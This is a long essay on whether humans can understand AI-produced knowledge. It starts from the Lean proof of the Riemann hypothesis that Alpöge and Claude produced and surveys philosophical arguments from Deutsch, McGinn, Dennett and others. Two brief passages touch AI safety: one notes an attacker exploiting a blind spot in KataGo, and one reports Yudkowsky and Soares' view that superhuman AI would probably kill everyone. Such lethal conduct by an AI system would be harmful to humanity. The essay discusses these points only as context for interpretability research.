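Newspapers have given the proof's length as 250,000 pages and as 60,000, but both numbers describe prose that Alpöge didn't publish. When he announced the proof, he wrote that a written version had reached more than 250,000 pages and that it would be inappropriate to post such "slop". Three days later he called the figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) quotes his explanation that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, so he had used the Lean code to make the text as long as possible. According to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), he had expected mathematicians to see the humour. Landymore gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but doesn't quote Alpöge for that number.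 *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave the length as 250,000 pages on 4 December.

Neither figure measures the argument. The first theorem in Claude's "book" began with the statement that a real number other than ½ is either greater or less than ½, and a text that spells out such obvious steps can be any length. The number of lines of Lean is a better measure, since the Lean code is what Alpöge released.

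Someone reading eight hours every day, at ten seconds a line, would read 2,880 lines a day and need about 16 years to finish. But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions, one for readability and one for brevity. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirms that the short edition proves the same five theorems and passes all the checks.

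| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,000,000 | 16 years |
| Final argument in the original, without the theory it relies on | 1,100,000 | 13 months |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | 3½ months |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | 26 days |

The extra length could not simply be deleted. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers who tried to strip out unused code automatically could remove at most about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. Most of the original built up theory that Mathlib lacked, by a very roundabout route. Only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments, the notes programmers leave for human readers.

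The 16-year estimate therefore measured the first draft. Understanding the proof could take longer than 26 days, because a reader can see what a line says in a few seconds but could spend a week on it without knowing the theory behind it. The edition that Sernau's team wrote for people to read is four times as long as their compact edition. Jay also converts the compact edition into fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but this assumes that the original corresponds to 250,000 pages, so the figure is no more reliable than the joke.

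### What people have learned from it

Mathematicians could describe the outline of the argument almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an interactive atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides it into one hard estimate and two standard steps that turn the estimate into the theorem. The estimate concerns sums like

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y.$$

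Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The sum over $n$ depends on where the primes are, and the last two terms cancel its expected size. For $y = 10$ the sum is 9.11, so $G(10)$ is $9.11 - 23.03 + 15.77$, or about 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ stays within roughly $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\log 2\pi$, which is about 1.84.

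The hard part of the proof shows that certain combinations of these sums stay below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ throughout some very long ranges of numbers, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. The next step shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part 0.6, for example, would eventually make the sums exceed that bound. So no zero has real part greater than ½. Zeros come in pairs symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none has real part less than ½ either.

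The idea behind the ceiling goes back to a method of Sergei Stepanov's, which rests on a fact about polynomials. If a polynomial of degree $d$ vanishes $M$ times over at each of $N$ points, then

$$N \cdot M \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{d}{M}.$$

A well-chosen polynomial with a large $M$ therefore shows that there can't be many points. Stepanov used this to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for a different kind of number system. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in theta lifts, which turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another. Each lift in a chain serves as one more repeated zero. Claude suggested using a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for primes up to $X$, and Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

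A specialist can learn something from that paragraph, which is only a few lines long, but it doesn't explain why the chain gives the estimate. Rubinstein has been writing a 265-page guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. Its 22 November version deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. McBurnett lists a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola that also identifies exactly which steps it accepts without proof. Both texts can rely on the Lean code for the parts they don't explain, so a reader knows that those parts are true without knowing why.

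Rubinstein has since added a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of other number systems, conditional on three published theorems. The extension would be better evidence of human understanding if we knew how much of it people had thought of themselves.

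So far, alien concepts don't seem to be the obstacle. Lean requires every new term to be defined using earlier ones, which gives readers somewhere to start, though it doesn't guarantee that they can grasp the term. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, concludes that the proof apparently needed no new kind of mathematics, and compares it to Deep Blue's brute-force search. Zador is not a mathematician and relied on automatic analysis of the text and code. I find the claim about new mathematics more plausible than the comparison to Deep Blue, because the length of the chain struck Alpöge as a surprising idea. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays from Quanta the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone knows all of that. Alpöge himself says that he has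 little mastery of some of the theory Claude used.

### Why some results are easier to digest

On 2 December, twelve days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic posted a result that was just as formally checked but only five pages long. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which concerns linear operators, the infinite-dimensional relatives of matrices. A subspace $M$ is invariant under an operator $T$ if $T$ never moves a point of $M$ out of it:

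$$T(M) \subseteq M.$$

Every square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows has an invariant subspace, one that the matrix maps into itself, other than zero and the whole space. This is because the matrix has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that it only multiplies by a number. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional (separable, complex) Hilbert space also has a closed invariant subspace other than those two. Claude's paper constructs an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras, says that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

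A counterexample has an advantage here because a reader has to understand only one object, but that can't be the whole explanation. Per Enflo's counterexample to the same question in a broader class of spaces took about 100 pages, and his paper was published six years after he submitted it in 1981. Five pages don't guarantee insight either, because a reader can verify that an operator has no invariant subspace and still wonder what made it possible to build one.

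A result is often easier to explain than its first proof suggests. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini gave a nearly complete proof, 500 pages long, that there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree, and most mathematicians ignored him. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel gave a complete proof in six pages.

Understanding also depends on whether anyone tries to make the result readable before releasing it. In August, Anthropic had announced a partial result from an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude wrote it up as a paper, and another employee worked with Claude on a Lean version. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied how the result related to earlier work. In November, Alpöge released the Lean code first because he couldn't bear to wait any longer. He expected short arguments to follow fairly quickly but hadn't had time to look for them, which is part of the reason people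 didn't understand the result in the first week.

OpenAI's release of 6 October shows that ordinary prose isn't enough either. It contained 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* reports that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check. Somebody has to read the other 400 or so to know whether they are right. Landymore calls OpenAI's proofs incomprehensible and impractically long.

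At least one reader, however, learned something from OpenAI's work. Alpöge says that he recognised one of its arguments as a version of Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros, and this was among the ideas that led to the Riemann proof. He could recognise it because he already knew the method, whereas a reader without that background would have seen only a list of correct statements.

### What happened after the four-colour theorem

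In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border have the same colour. They used a computer to go through almost 2,000 cases, and nobody could check the proof by hand. Mathematicians have had fifty years since then to understand it.

People could follow the strategy, which was to show that a smallest map needing five colours can't exist. Draw each region as a dot and join neighbouring regions with lines, adding extra lines until every gap is a triangle. If $d(v)$ is the number of lines at the dot $v$, a formula of Euler's gives

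$$\sum_v \bigl(6 - d(v)\bigr) = 12.$$

Because the total is positive, some region must have five neighbours or fewer. If a smallest map needing five colours had a region with three neighbours, we could remove that region, colour the rest of the map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. So a smallest map needing five colours can't contain such a region. A slightly longer argument rules out four neighbours, but nobody found one that worked for five. Appel and Haken instead drew up a long list of larger arrangements of regions, proved that every remaining map must contain at least one of them, and used a computer to rule out each one.

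In 1997, Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements. In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof, which removed any remaining doubt about the programs. Mathematicians also applied the method of counting and redistributing the numbers $6 - d(v)$ to many other colouring problems. But the 1997 and 2005 proofs still relied on a computer to check hundreds of cases, and neither gave a short reason why four colours suffice. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that he thought the long controversy over the theorem had little to do with whether it was true and came from people's continuing wish to understand the proof.

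I expect the Riemann proof to be easier to understand than the proof of the four-colour theorem. Twenty years of work cut the four-colour list of cases to a third, but Sernau's team cut the Riemann code by a factor of more than 200 in five days. Most of that code builds general theory, which people can learn once and use everywhere. A list of separate cases may have no shorter summary. The four-colour proof was easier in one respect, because Appel and Haken designed the argument themselves and left only the cases to the computer, so two people could always explain it.

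### Whether an unread proof is enough

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians should expect a proof to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, as well as being correct. They also value that anyone can, in principle, go back over a proof without trusting somebody else, whereas someone who runs a Lean checker has to trust software.

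They concede that the proofs mathematicians publish often have gaps and small mistakes. The traditional defence is that someone could formalise them. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI and made public on the same day as Alpöge's, shows how weak that defence can be when nobody has done so. According to McBurnett, about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. Mathematicians could read the argument, but it wasn't a proof because all of it depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

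A theorem is also useful before people understand it. Yates points out that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those are now theorems, and people can use them without knowing about theta lifts. So I don't think "empty triumph" is right. De Toffoli and Duede have a stronger case about insight, which most mathematicians want from a proof and the checkers don't provide.

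Before the Riemann proof appeared, Terence Tao called for less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on "proof digestion", which includes refereeing, explaining and rewriting. In the lecture, which McBurnett quotes, he said the most valuable stage is the last one, finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Mathematical institutions still mostly reward the first proof. Forshaw reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, hasn't decided what to do, because it wrote its rules before AI could produce such proofs.

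AI can help with digestion, but only some of its help is easy to check. If Claude rewrites Lean code, a computer can confirm that the new version proves the same theorem. No such test exists for an explanation in English. Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed" so far, because AI spends too long on trivial points and too little time on interesting ones. In the fault-finding experiment, clear explanations taught people nothing measurable, which is another reason to test whether readers learn from AI's explanations.

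### The proof and the model that wrote it

People could check, shorten and explain the Riemann proof without looking inside Claude, because the Lean code is one of the model's outputs. The argument from computational transparency starts from access to a model's weights and activations, which Anthropic doesn't publish for Claude. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter worries that people won't understand what AI scientists produce, and he too treats this as separate from the problem of seeing what happens inside them.

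Someone who mastered the proof would know why the Riemann hypothesis is true but not how Claude came to suggest a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts. Similarly, BinProp can explain why a chess move is good without explaining how Stockfish chose it. Inspecting Claude might also help people understand the mathematics, for instance by showing which analogy it was following at a crucial step. Current tools are far from doing this for a whole proof, because an attribution graph covers the choice of one token and 17 million lines contain at least 17 million tokens.

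The case is still a useful test of the argument, because the code is much more transparent than any neural network. Every symbol has an exact definition, and every step follows from earlier ones by known rules. Researchers who read activations have neither advantage. If experts with this much access couldn't say why the theorem was true, access to billions of weights won't be enough by itself to understand a network. But within a week of starting with a text they couldn't read, the experts had an outline and a far shorter version. This suggests that people may be able to recover an understanding of such results when they have good tools and a way to check their work.

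A formal proof covers only what a system can write as a proof. Much of what AlphaZero knows about chess isn't in that form, and neither is most of natural science. The physicist Mario Krenn, who uses computers to design experiments, fears that AI will produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. An experiment can show that such a solution works, but only under the conditions tested, so understanding matters more when people want to go beyond those conditions.

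Carter goes further and claims that people can't use a discovery they can't interpret. His own example of metformin suggests otherwise. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over some 70 years, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. People could rely instead on a long series of animal studies and clinical trials, and Carter doubts that AI's discoveries will always come with such a history.

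In a more hopeful case, Krenn's program Melvin proposed an optical experiment that his group couldn't understand at first. They eventually worked out that it relied on overlapping the paths of photons, a method other physicists had used in the early 1990s. The group could then use the technique to design new experiments themselves.

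## Whether anything knowable is beyond human understanding

Krenn's group could work out what Melvin had done because other physicists had already used the same method. Another puzzling result might rest on something unfamiliar, or even on something people can't learn. But Bau, McGrath and colleagues concluded that no cognitive mystery is beyond the reach of people with the right tools. Examples from chess or mathematics can't establish a claim this broad, because they don't rule out exceptions elsewhere. The claim needs a general argument, and the best-known one comes from the physicist David Deutsch.

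### Deutsch's argument

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch replies to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that human brains might be unable to understand some aspects of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch asks what the brain would lack, and considers two answers.

The first is speed and memory. People already make up for a shortage of these with computers, and before that they used pencil and paper. Deutsch quotes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." He thinks such aids are enough because of a discovery about computers. In 1936 Alan Turing described a universal machine $U$ that can imitate any other computing machine $M$. Given a description of $M$, written $\langle M\rangle$, and an input $x$, it produces whatever $M$ would have produced:

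$$U(\langle M\rangle, x) = M(x).$$

An adding machine can only add, but a machine that can store and follow any instructions can compute anything that any other machine can, so only its speed and memory can be improved. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal in this sense. If so, a person with enough time and paper could carry out any computation that a superhuman AI could.

The second answer is that human minds lack some quality that no equipment could supply. Deutsch regards this as a claim that the world can't be explained, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". He thinks we have no more reason to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain than in the Greek myth of Persephone.

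The argument so far is about computing, and Deutsch extends it to explaining. He thinks that a mind able to create explanations can create any explanation, which makes it a universal explainer. Humans acquired this ability in a single jump, and he expects AI to acquire it the same way. A superintelligence would then be a faster person with a better memory, and people could in principle understand anything it understood. Deutsch calls the extension to explaining a guess, allows that there might be other levels of universality, and writes that he "tentatively" assumes there aren't.

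Some of Deutsch's admirers are less cautious than he is. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* derives the idea of universal explainers directly from Turing's work. It argues that a computer program can emulate anything a physical object does, so reality "can be computed and therefore explained."

### Running a computation without understanding it

Being able to carry out every step of a computation does not guarantee understanding how it works. Nanda's team trained a small network to add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. A person could work out the network's answer to 3 plus 5 by hand with about 250,000 multiplications, which at 30 seconds each would take around nine months of eight-hour days. After all that, the person might still not realize that the network's method places numbers around a circle.

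By contrast, someone who has heard of the circle method can explain why the network gets the answer right without doing any of those multiplications. So running a computation isn't enough to understand it, and often isn't necessary.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering one string of Chinese characters with another. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand the conversation. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if that is true, it doesn't support Deutsch's argument, which requires the person to understand. Einstein could take a result he had worked out on paper back into his head and reason with it, but after nine months of multiplying, our calculator could take away only the number 8.

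Deutsch's defenders reply that he never equated computing with understanding. He uses universal computation to argue that a lack of processing power is no obstacle, and treats explaining as a further ability. Otherwise he would have had no reason to discuss whether there are levels between the two. On this reading, the person with the pencil still has explaining to do after getting the answer. They can ask why the method works, guess that the numbers lie on a circle, and check the guess against their intermediate results, which is roughly what Nanda's team did.

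This is a good reply, but it gives up the support of Turing's theorem. The theorem supports Deutsch only if explaining is the same as computing, and in that case the nine months of multiplication would be a counterexample. Treating explaining as a different ability removes the counterexample, but Turing proved nothing about that ability, and nobody has defined it exactly enough to prove that humans have it in full.

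Some ideas may be beyond human understanding even if, as a defender can argue, understanding is a physical process that any universal computer could run and the human brain is such a computer. People can't wipe their brains and load a new program. They can only learn, starting from the brain they were born with, and they may not be able to reach every idea that way. Someone who emulated a superhuman mind on paper would be like the man in the Chinese room, who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language.

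Paper is also a limited substitute for memory. It can store any number of results, but a person has to hold several in mind at once to see how they are connected. People often overcome this limit by inventing a single concept that combines many details, as chess players did with "fork". Deutsch's position requires that such a concept, or a chain of them, always exist for anything that can be explained.

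People have explained the inside of stars and the chemistry of inheritance, though their ancestors didn't need to understand either to survive. This is good evidence that human understanding extends far beyond what evolution required. But it can't show that human understanding has no limit, because a record of what people have understood will never include something that nobody could think of.

### Minds with built-in limits

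The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) argues that anyone who accepts modern biology should expect mysteries. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and Chomsky sees no reason why minds should be different. Rats never learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Mysteries are relative to a species. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, and a differently built intelligence might find our mysteries simple.

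Chomsky grants Deutsch that the search for better explanations may go on forever, but replies that "infinite is of course not the same as limitless." For example, the set of English sentences is infinite but doesn't include any Greek ones.

The logic is sound, but the example isn't ideal for Chomsky's purpose. English speakers can learn Greek, and a translator can put a Greek sentence into English, if sometimes clumsily. He needs an example of a truth that no human could learn to express in any language. The analogy with arms and wings shows that human minds must have some limits, which nobody disputes, since no one can picture a million separate objects at once. It doesn't show that any true theory of the world lies outside those limits.

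The philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) called the general idea epistemic boundedness, the thesis that something in our make-up limits the kinds of problems we can solve, and therefore what we can know. He argued, without relying on evolution, that any finite mind has a structure that determines what it can represent, so there will be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. If he is right, a superintelligence would also have blind spots, which might or might not coincide with ours.

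Colin McGinn went further and named a particular truth that he thinks people can't reach. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind's ways of forming concepts can't be extended to grasp it. To show that this is possible, he imagines a mind whose every idea is a copy of something it has perceived. Such a mind could see water boil and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It would always be baffled, even though nothing in the world is itself mysterious.

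McGinn believes that people are in this position with consciousness. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain why brain activity comes with experience, but that people cannot understand this property. Introspection shows them their experiences but not how those depend on the brain, and he argues that studying the brain reveals its physical workings but not why there is any experience at all. Deutsch disagrees. According to Scientific American's *Is science infinite*, he thinks that "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery" and that consciousness is eminently worth understanding.

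McGinn later conjectured that the limit exists because people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, and consciousness can't be explained this way. But a neural network can, at least at the lowest level, where it consists of simple operations that combine according to known rules. So someone could accept everything McGinn argues about consciousness and still expect people to work out how a network plays chess. But if his conjecture is right, people couldn't understand something an AI knew, perhaps about consciousness itself, if the AI couldn't convey it in terms of parts and laws.

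### Whether such a limit would be supernatural

McGinn explicitly rejected the supernatural two decades before Deutsch's book, insisting that whatever links mind and brain is as natural as anything else in biology. A property is no less real because some species can't conceive of it. Monkeys, for example, can't form the concept of an electron, but electrons are still natural.

Fodor has some sympathy with the other side. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his London Review of Books review of McGinn's book, he says that the only substantive notion of explanation we have is explanation for us. He then asks how having no explanation of consciousness would differ from having one that only God can understand. He means that it is little comfort to hear that a mystery has a natural solution if nobody can ever have it. He is not defending Deutsch or the idea of universal explainers.

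However, something can be natural and still be beyond a species' understanding. Monkeys can't understand electrons, but we can explain them and see that they are natural. Deutsch's charge therefore doesn't prove that human understanding is unlimited. It works better as advice to scientists, because the claim that nobody could understand something yields no predictions and gives people a reason to stop looking.

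Deutsch can reply that monkeys are the wrong comparison, because they never made the jump to universality. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) raises a similar possibility, that other animals may have fixed limits, as an adding machine does, while human thought can be extended indefinitely, like a universal computer. The comparison with monkeys holds if there is no such threshold, or if there is another one above ours. Otherwise, facts about rats and monkeys are no evidence about people. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* calls Rees's view the more scientific one, because natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. But natural selection didn't shape people for chess or number theory either, so our origins alone don't settle whether there was a jump.

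### What tools add to a brain

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought McGinn was wrong to consider the brain without its tools. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of McGinn's book, Dennett (1991) says that brains without pencil and paper probably couldn't grasp even long division, let alone calculus. In his view, people would be as limited as McGinn claims if they hadn't learned to hand over much of the work to tools they made.

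However, long division can be used to argue either side. Many schoolchildren can do it perfectly without knowing why it works. Pencil and paper extend what they can calculate, but they need a teacher or a good deal of thought to understand the procedure.

Dennett's other objection is harder to answer. McGinn's monkeys aren't baffled by electrons, because they can't understand the question, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to write books about it. Dennett therefore challenges McGinn to find a real creature that definitely understands some question but could never understand the answer. McGinn does say that children are often in this position, but most of them become able to understand the answer as they grow up. The mind he imagines that can think only in copies of its perceptions fits the description better, but it isn't a real creature.

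Dennett also uses Chomsky's and Fodor's views on language against them. Both hold that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so Dennett asks why these wouldn't include the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. This argument has a gap, because a person can parse a sentence and still not grasp what it claims. Most English speakers can follow the grammar of "the state is a vector in a Hilbert space", but few know what it means. Dennett agrees that some phenomena might in principle remain beyond human understanding forever, and objects only to McGinn's confidence that consciousness is one of them.

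Boudry and colleagues extend the idea of tools to other people. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists found the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues think the scientific community does. This would relax the argument's fourth premise, which requires a person to learn the concepts. A group can understand something in this way as long as each member understands a part and how it fits with the neighbouring parts, as the programmers who maintain Linux do. If a thousand people each did a share of a network's multiplications, they would finish sooner than one person but wouldn't understand the network any better.

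A further problem arises when the tool is an AI. Boudry and colleagues count computer models of the climate among the aids that extend human thought, and say that computers do the hardest part of the work. If any tool is allowed, then a person with a copy of Stockfish already understands chess at a superhuman level, and people can trivially understand whatever knowledge their machines contain. The claim is interesting only if understanding requires something to end up in the person's head. A reasonable test is whether the person can use what they have learned to solve a new case or spot a mistake by the tool.

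### A true theory that nobody finds intuitive

Both sides can cite Newton's gravity, a case from Chomsky's history of physics. Galileo and his successors thought that people understood something only if a skilled craftsman could, in principle, build a machine that worked the same way. Newton's gravity failed this test because it acts across empty space without contact. Newton called the idea "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could accept it, and spent years looking for a way around it. Later physicists stopped worrying about the problem. According to Chomsky, they had quietly lowered their aim from understanding the world itself to building theories of it that people could understand.

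Neural networks go against Galileo's standard, because people can build one and copy it exactly without being able to explain how it does what it does.

Chomsky takes the history of gravity as evidence that people have already reached a limit to their understanding. Other philosophers see an achievement, since Newton's theory was extremely accurate whether or not anyone could picture how gravity worked. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, base their answer to McGinn on this difference between having a true theory of something and grasping the theory intuitively, which gives four possible situations.

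| Can people have the true theory? | Can they grasp a theory intuitively? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, the true one | The earth goes round the sun |
| Yes | No, not the true one | A quantum particle in two places at once, perhaps |
| No | Yes, but only a false one | A neat, mistaken theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | No | The true theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |

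Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn argues for the last row with evidence that fits the second row equally well. He describes how people's heads spin when they try to connect mind and brain. Quantum mechanics is also baffling. The physicist Richard Feynman said nobody understands it, but physicists still have a theory that makes extremely accurate predictions. So bafflement is a poor sign that a true theory is out of reach. Vlerick and Boudry add in a footnote that this defeats McGinn's argument but doesn't show that his conclusion is false.

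A tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, is a simpler illustration. Nobody can picture one as they picture a cube, but anyone can count its corners. Each corner has four coordinates, all either 0 or 1, so there are $2^4 = 16$ corners. An edge joins two corners that differ in one coordinate. Each corner therefore has four edges, and since every edge has two ends, there are

$$\frac{16 \times 4}{2} = 32$$

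edges. The same reasoning for a cube gives 8 corners and 12 edges, which a reader can check against a box.

This distinction defends science against McGinn better than it defends the argument from computational transparency. Vlerick and Boudry allow that people might possess a correct theory that nobody can ever grasp. The Riemann proof was close to that in its first days. The argument from computational transparency goes further, because its last two premises require people to form the concepts and learn them.

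However, people can understand something without being able to picture it. Someone who counts the corners of a tesseract knows why there are 16 and could do the same in five dimensions. Intuition can also improve with practice. Boudry and colleagues describe how a beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, while an expert often senses that an answer is wrong before finding the mistake. Physicists develop this intuition partly through analogies, and one analogy can support the next. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain, and two centuries later Ernest Rutherford could explain the atom by comparing it to planets in orbit. Physicists later discarded Rutherford's picture, but students still use it as a step towards better ones.

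Boudry and colleagues therefore expect that if there is a limit, each further step will take more work, but progress will never have to stop. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago and concluding that a species that evolved among slow, middle-sized objects could never understand curved space. Humans now understand it, even though their brains have hardly changed since then.

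They say pessimists must show that no possible combination of tools, present or future, would help with a supposed mystery. Nobody could show this by going through the tools one at a time. But optimists can't show that some combination will work for every case either, so the demand leaves the general question open. It does count against a confident pessimist such as McGinn, who has to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that nobody can understand it. Even so, it isn't contradictory to know that a question can't be answered. Computer scientists have proved that no program can solve certain problems, and they didn't have to solve the problems first.

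Even if human understanding only slows down and never reaches a fixed limit, that is less reassuring when something else is advancing quickly. Boudry and colleagues themselves accept that only a few people, and eventually nobody, might be able to follow some theories.

### Explanatory optimism, strong and weak

Deutsch's claim covers everything that can be explained. Research on neural networks needs a narrower claim, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi state in two versions. Both concern an intelligence that has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class", meaning that its workings contain explanations of some limited level of difficulty, even if it never states them. The strong principle of explanatory optimism is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence, and the weak principle is that they can understand most of its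 important behaviour.

The principles assume that people have as much time as they need, along with memory aids, other tools and good explanations. They imply that suitable explanations exist, but not that anyone will find them. One important alien concept would refute the strong principle, while the weak principle could still be true if there were a few.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi model the idea on computers, as Deutsch does. Just as one universal machine can simulate another, one mind might be able to understand any other in the same complexity class. They leave defining the class to later work and say that they provide no arguments for the truth of the conjecture.

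The content of the strong principle depends on the missing definition. The principle would be true but empty if the class contained only minds that people can understand, and as bold and hard to prove as Deutsch's claim if it contained every possible mind. Computer scientists can compare the power of two machines because they know exactly what it means for one to simulate the other. Nobody has defined as exactly what it means for one mind to understand another, and the nine months of multiplication show that simulation is not enough for understanding.

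The weak principle has its own difficulty, which is the word "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest measuring how much of a network is understood by how much of the variation in its behaviour an explanation accounts for. By that measure, someone could understand nearly all of KataGo's play and still miss the ring of stones, which rarely came up until an attacker aimed for it. To know when a system will fail, they would need to understand the rest of its behaviour too.

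Mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak version of the principle, but that is no evidence that the principle is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a convincing argument against the weak version should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on.

The best support so far is that researchers have worked out how small neural networks add numbers, and that chess grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero. These successes fit both principles, but they also fit the view that people will understand simple systems and not complicated ones.

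### Understandable in principle, but perhaps not in time

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that intelligence is a natural phenomenon that people can in principle understand. They disagree with the pessimists on this question, although they are known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

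One of their reasons is that scientists once widely believed, wrongly, that chemistry and physics could never explain life. The physicist Lord Kelvin still endorsed a separate "vital principle" in 1903. This evidence has the same weakness as Deutsch's record of successes, because we can't distinguish a mystery that people will never solve from one they haven't solved yet. Fodor similarly observes that pessimists about consciousness point to a history of failure, while optimists point to problems that seemed hopeless until somebody had a good idea.

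Their argument from regularity is better because it is about intelligence in particular. The brains that evolved to chip stone axes could also design nuclear reactors, without evolving a special organ to do so. Intelligence must therefore rely on something general, and science is good at finding general patterns. On a smaller scale, some people with amnesia tell the same joke word for word each time a nurse comes in. A stable process must produce the joke, and in principle somebody could trace it.

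Mathematicians have already found precise definitions for some ideas that once seemed hopelessly vague, such as what makes one hypothesis simpler than another. Deep Blue's engineers understood the principles behind it, which shows that a system can be superhuman at something and still be comprehensible.

None of these reasons applies directly to a particular language model. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a model like ChatGPT has a short, complete description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour might be scattered over a thousand places in the network. They compare this to a log fire. People know what fire is and how to make and use it, but nobody can say which splinter of a burning log will be the first ember to drift away. Similarly, a mature science of intelligence might explain what all minds have in common but leave much of any one model unexplained.

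Their position is therefore consistent, and it is more hopeful than McGinn's but less hopeful than that of Bau, McGrath and colleagues. They think that scientists could one day understand intelligence well enough to build a superintelligence safely, but that humanity is nowhere near doing so and that ChatGPT might remain hard to understand after decades of study. Their warning about AI doesn't depend on either view, because a machine could be just as dangerous whether or not people could eventually have understood it.

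Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI today is more like alchemy than chemistry. An alchemist in 1500 who believed that people could understand why metals rust would have been right, but people didn't find the explanation for almost three more centuries.

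## Limits set by size and computing time

A large model has too many weights for a person to read one at a time. At one per second, without sleep, a trillion weights would take about 31,700 years. The 226,000 weights of the network that adds on a circle would take less than three days, but nobody needs to read them, because the circle method accounts for most of what they do. The effort needed to understand a model therefore depends mainly on whether it has a short description and how hard that description is to find.

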